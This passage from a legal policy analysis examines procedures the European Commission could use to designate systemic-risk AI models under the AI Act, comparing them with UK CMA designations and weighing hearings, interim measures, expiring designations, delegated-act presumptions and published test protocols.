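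A mistaken designation also does less immediate harm in the UK, because the main duties come from conduct requirements that the CMA imposes separately. It began consulting on the requirements for Google's search services on 28 January 2026, more than a year after it opened the case. In the EU, designating an AI model triggers the systemic-risk duties at once, which is a reason to be more careful beforehand.

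A company can challenge a UK designation before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, but only on ordinary judicial-review grounds, such as an error of law, an unfair procedure or an irrational conclusion. Under section 103 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the tribunal can cancel the decision and send it back to the Competition and Markets Authority. A challenge doesn't suspend the decision unless the tribunal orders it. Henderson Chambers' *A new legal dawn for Big Tech in the UK* (2025) contrasts this limited review with findings that a company abused a dominant position, which the company can appeal on the merits.

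Apple and Google declined to appeal against their designations under the new regime, according to the CMA's chief executive (Menon, 2026, *UK digital market intervention plans coming within weeks, Cardell says*). Henderson Chambers had expected a number of challenges to the CMA's early decisions. The lack of appeals is only weak evidence that the companies thought the procedure was fair, because the grounds for review were narrow, there were few duties to contest yet, and both companies can still challenge the conduct requirements.

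Judicial review in the UK is broadly similar to the limited review that EU courts apply to technical judgements, so the CMA's speed is due more to its deadline than to unusually lenient judges.

### A short fixed hearing

The Commission could announce a standard timetable for qualitative designations. For example, it could send its preliminary views and all the important test results on day 0, receive the provider's reply on day 21 and hold a meeting on day 28. It could send any new evidence by day 35, allow comments until day 42 and decide by day 56. This would meet the legal minimum for a hearing, even if Article 94 applies, and take just under the 57 days in the example.

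The Commission could do this without new legislation. Article 96 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires it to develop guidelines on how to apply the Act in practice. Designation isn't among the subjects listed, but the list begins with "in particular", so it isn't complete. A binding timetable would be harder, because Article 52 doesn't authorise the Commission to adopt procedural rules.

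A fixed timetable is easiest to challenge when the Commission follows it too strictly. For example, if the Commission sends the main test results on day 15, it can't insist on a full reply by day 21. But the provider would have trouble justifying an extension for a study it could have started on day 0.

The legislators could go further and copy the British rule that a missed deadline counts as a decision not to designate. That would press officials to decide on time, but it would also reward a provider for answering slowly. The UK law reduces this problem by letting the CMA extend the period in some circumstances and investigate the same company again later. Even so, a temporary delay in designating a dangerous AI model could cause harm. A deadline without that consequence, like the DMA's 12-month target, seems safer, although the Commission may miss it by a few weeks, as it did with the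 cloud services.

### Designation first, hearing afterwards

If Article 94 covers designations, the Commission could use the exception for urgent cases in Article 18 of the EU's product-surveillance regulation to hear the provider after the decision.

Article 88 adds some support for that reading of Article 94, because it requires the Commission to take Article 94's guarantees into account when it supervises and enforces Chapter V, which contains the designation rules. A provider that opposed using the exception could reply that the Commission isn't enforcing anything when it decides which rules apply.

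With the invented figures, designating the model first and holding an error-free hearing over the following month leads to a loss of 0.7 × 1 × 1 = 0.7 units, compared with 3 units for a one-month hearing beforehand. But officials who have just announced a decision may not want to reverse it. If they correct only half of their mistakes after the hearing and the rest last the full eight months, the loss is 0.7 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 8) = 3.15 units, slightly more than if they had heard the provider first.

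A different team should therefore carry out the review, with the power to withdraw the designation within a few weeks. The provider shouldn't need the "new" reasons that Article 52(5) requires for a reassessment, because it would be making its first defence.

The main dispute in court would be about urgency. EU courts allow authorities to hear a terrorist suspect only after the initial freeze of the suspect's assets, because a warning would let the suspect move the money. A model provider could similarly publish its weights after receiving the Commission's preliminary views. But the comparison is flawed because an asset freeze immediately stops the suspect from moving the money, while a designation doesn't expressly prohibit publication.

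The Commission's case would be even weaker if it had studied the model for six months and then claimed it couldn't wait another two weeks. The exception fits a sudden discovery, such as a test showing that a widely used model can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself.

The provider would still have to sue within about ten weeks of the first decision, even if the review wasn't finished. If the Commission then replaced the decision, the provider could adapt its lawsuit under the court's rules.

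### Can interim measures replace a designation?

The Commission has a faster power than designation. Under Article 5(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation, it can order interim measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market. It needs two things:

- urgency, because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects
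- a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning that an infringement appears likely at first sight

The second condition makes the power a poor substitute for a designation the Commission hasn't made yet. The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has no duty under Article 55 to test for systemic risks or reduce them, so failing to do either doesn't infringe the Act, however dangerous the model may be.

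If a chatbot model just below the computation threshold is as capable as the most advanced models, the Commission could argue that the systemic-risk duties already apply and that the provider committed an infringement by not notifying the Commission. This is a reasonable basis for interim measures, although the Commission's FAQ weakens the argument.

The argument wouldn't work for a model the Commission wants to designate for its impact alone, because the duty to notify depends on capabilities. It would also be weak for ESM3. So before designation, the power is most useful when the model probably falls under the systemic-risk rules anyway.

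Suppose the provider of a dangerous model has no copyright policy, which infringes Article 53. Article 5(3) doesn't expressly require the infringement to cause the danger. But a court would probably want some connection, since taking a model off the market over a missing copyright policy would be disproportionate.

Article 5(3) could cause disputes in three other ways. It lets the Commission order measures "before opening proceedings" that may lead to a fine, but doesn't provide for measures once proceedings have opened. It sets no maximum duration for the measures. It also doesn't mention a hearing, though the hearing rules in Article 94 clearly cover enforcement measures like these.

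A provider could also make a more basic objection, that only the legislators could create a power to keep models off the market. The Commission adopted the regulation to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and fine proceedings, and the provider could argue that such a power is more than a detail. The Commission would answer that Article 93 of the Act already lets it seek such restrictions. But Article 93 provides for requests, backed by a fine if the provider doesn't comply, so the objection has some force.

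Article 93 may itself be more useful for an undesignated model. In Osborne Clarke's text, the Commission may request a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", and the article doesn't expressly require an infringement or a designation. The provider would argue that the power can't be this broad, because the same article requires an evaluation and a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission may request milder safety measures, and a court might well agree. The Commission should therefore have strong evidence of danger before it relies on this power.

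An interim restriction also does more harm than a designation if the model is safe. Suppose that keeping a safe model off the market does 3 units of harm a month, and that the restriction cuts the harm from a risky model by 80%, from 10 units a month to 2. If the model has a 30% chance of being risky, the expected harm for each month of the hearing is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.7 units, only slightly less than the 3 units expected without the restriction. If the chance is 60%, the restriction cuts the expected monthly harm from 6 units to 2.4.

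### A designation that expires

The European Commission's text of Article 52 does not seem to prevent the Commission from setting an end date when it designates a model. The Commission may decide not to designate a model, so it can probably also designate one for a limited period, such as nine months. When that period ended, it would have to designate the model again or let the designation lapse.

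A fixed end date would help providers whose models fall behind the frontier. The Commission would have to justify keeping a model under the rules after that date, so the provider wouldn't have to persuade it to reassess the model. The end date would also limit the harm from a mistaken designation. In the invented example, wrongly designating a safe model for nine months does 0.7 × 1 × 9 = 6.3 units of harm, compared with 21 if the designation lasts until an ordinary court judgment.

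UK designations expire after five years. Under section 10 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the CMA must begin a new investigation at least nine months before a designation ends, and the designation lapses if the CMA then misses its deadline. Five years is too long for an AI model, since a designation made in December 2021, before ChatGPT was released, would only be ending now.

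The provider may need months to evaluate its model, so a three-month designation could expire before the results arrived. Nine months would give the Commission time to use those results when it decides whether to renew the designation.

Each renewal would be a new decision, with its own hearing, reasons and evidence. If the Commission copied its old decision after better models had come out, it would probably lose in court. But a provider might struggle to get a judgment before the designation expired, since even ByteDance's expedited case took about eight months.

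Setting an end date for a designation doesn't allow the Commission to rely on weaker evidence. However long the designation lasts, Article 51 requires the Commission to find that the model matches the most advanced ones in capability or impact. Only the legislators could allow provisional designations on weaker evidence, for example on a well-founded suspicion and for no more than 90 days.

If they did, they should limit the duties too. Protecting the weights against theft and reporting serious incidents are useful from the first day, while a full testing programme might not produce anything within 90 days. A temporary ban on publishing the weights would prevent the one irreversible step, but it would burden open-source developers heavily. The provider would challenge such a ban as disproportionate, and the legislators' best defence would be its short duration.

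### More presumptions by delegated act

The Commission could also avoid some disputes by setting numerical criteria. Article 51 lets it adopt delegated acts to amend the computation threshold and "supplement benchmarks and indicators". Article 52(4) also lets it specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII.

The Commission can clearly use these powers to lower the computation threshold, and probably to change the existing presumption about 10,000 registered business users. It is less certain that it can create a new presumption based on test results, such as a rule that any model scoring above 85% on a certain test has high-impact capabilities unless its provider proves otherwise. The provider would argue that the legislators allowed new benchmarks only as evidence, and created the computation presumption themselves. EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation to the Parliament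 and the Council, and deciding who bears the burden of proof may well be one of them.

The Commission could reduce this risk by treating the score as an indicator it must consider rather than as a presumption. That would save less time, because the Commission would still have to prove equivalence.

Delegated acts are also too slow for an emergency. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object after the Commission adopts one, and either can extend that period by another three. A new threshold set by delegated act mainly helps with later models.

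Even a valid presumption could work badly. Developers usually want high scores, but if a high score triggers expensive duties, they have a reason to make a model do slightly worse on that one test. Several tests would be harder to game. The Commission would also have to keep raising the threshold as scores rise.

Providers would lose some protection, since the right to be heard before an individual decision doesn't apply to general rules. They would have to make their case in a rebuttal, under a standard that may be nearly as strict as the one in the TikTok case. That seems acceptable if the number predicts danger well, but if it doesn't, the Commission saves time by making providers bear the consequences of its mistakes.

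### Test protocols published in advance

Much of a hearing about an AI model would concern how the Commission tested it. The Commission could settle many of these questions before it has a particular model in mind. A published protocol could specify:

- how the Commission chooses the comparison models, and on what date
- how many attempts each model gets, and which tools it may use
- how large a gap still counts as equivalent
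- how officials check for leaked questions and errors in marking
- when the provider may ask for a repeat test

The CMA did something similar on a small scale. Before running a consumer survey for its digital markets investigations, it published the proposed method and a draft questionnaire and invited comments. It opened the consultation on the mobile and search questions on 24 January 2025 and closed it four days later. An AI protocol would need a longer consultation, but the Commission could hold it when no designation decision was pending.

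The provider could still argue that the protocol was unsuitable for its model, but the hearing could concentrate on that argument and on whether officials had followed the protocol. It would also be harder to accuse the Commission of choosing an eight-point gap because the model was seven points behind.

The Commission can adopt such a protocol under present law, as guidelines or, for the benchmarks, in a delegated act. Guidelines are probably better at first because it can change them faster, though it would have to justify departing from them.

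A designation could fail in court if officials apply a test protocol mechanically, as happened with the formula in the coal-tar pitch case. For example, if the protocol gives a model five attempts per question but its users routinely give it 100, officials have to consider what the extra attempts would change. They should publish the method but keep the test questions secret.
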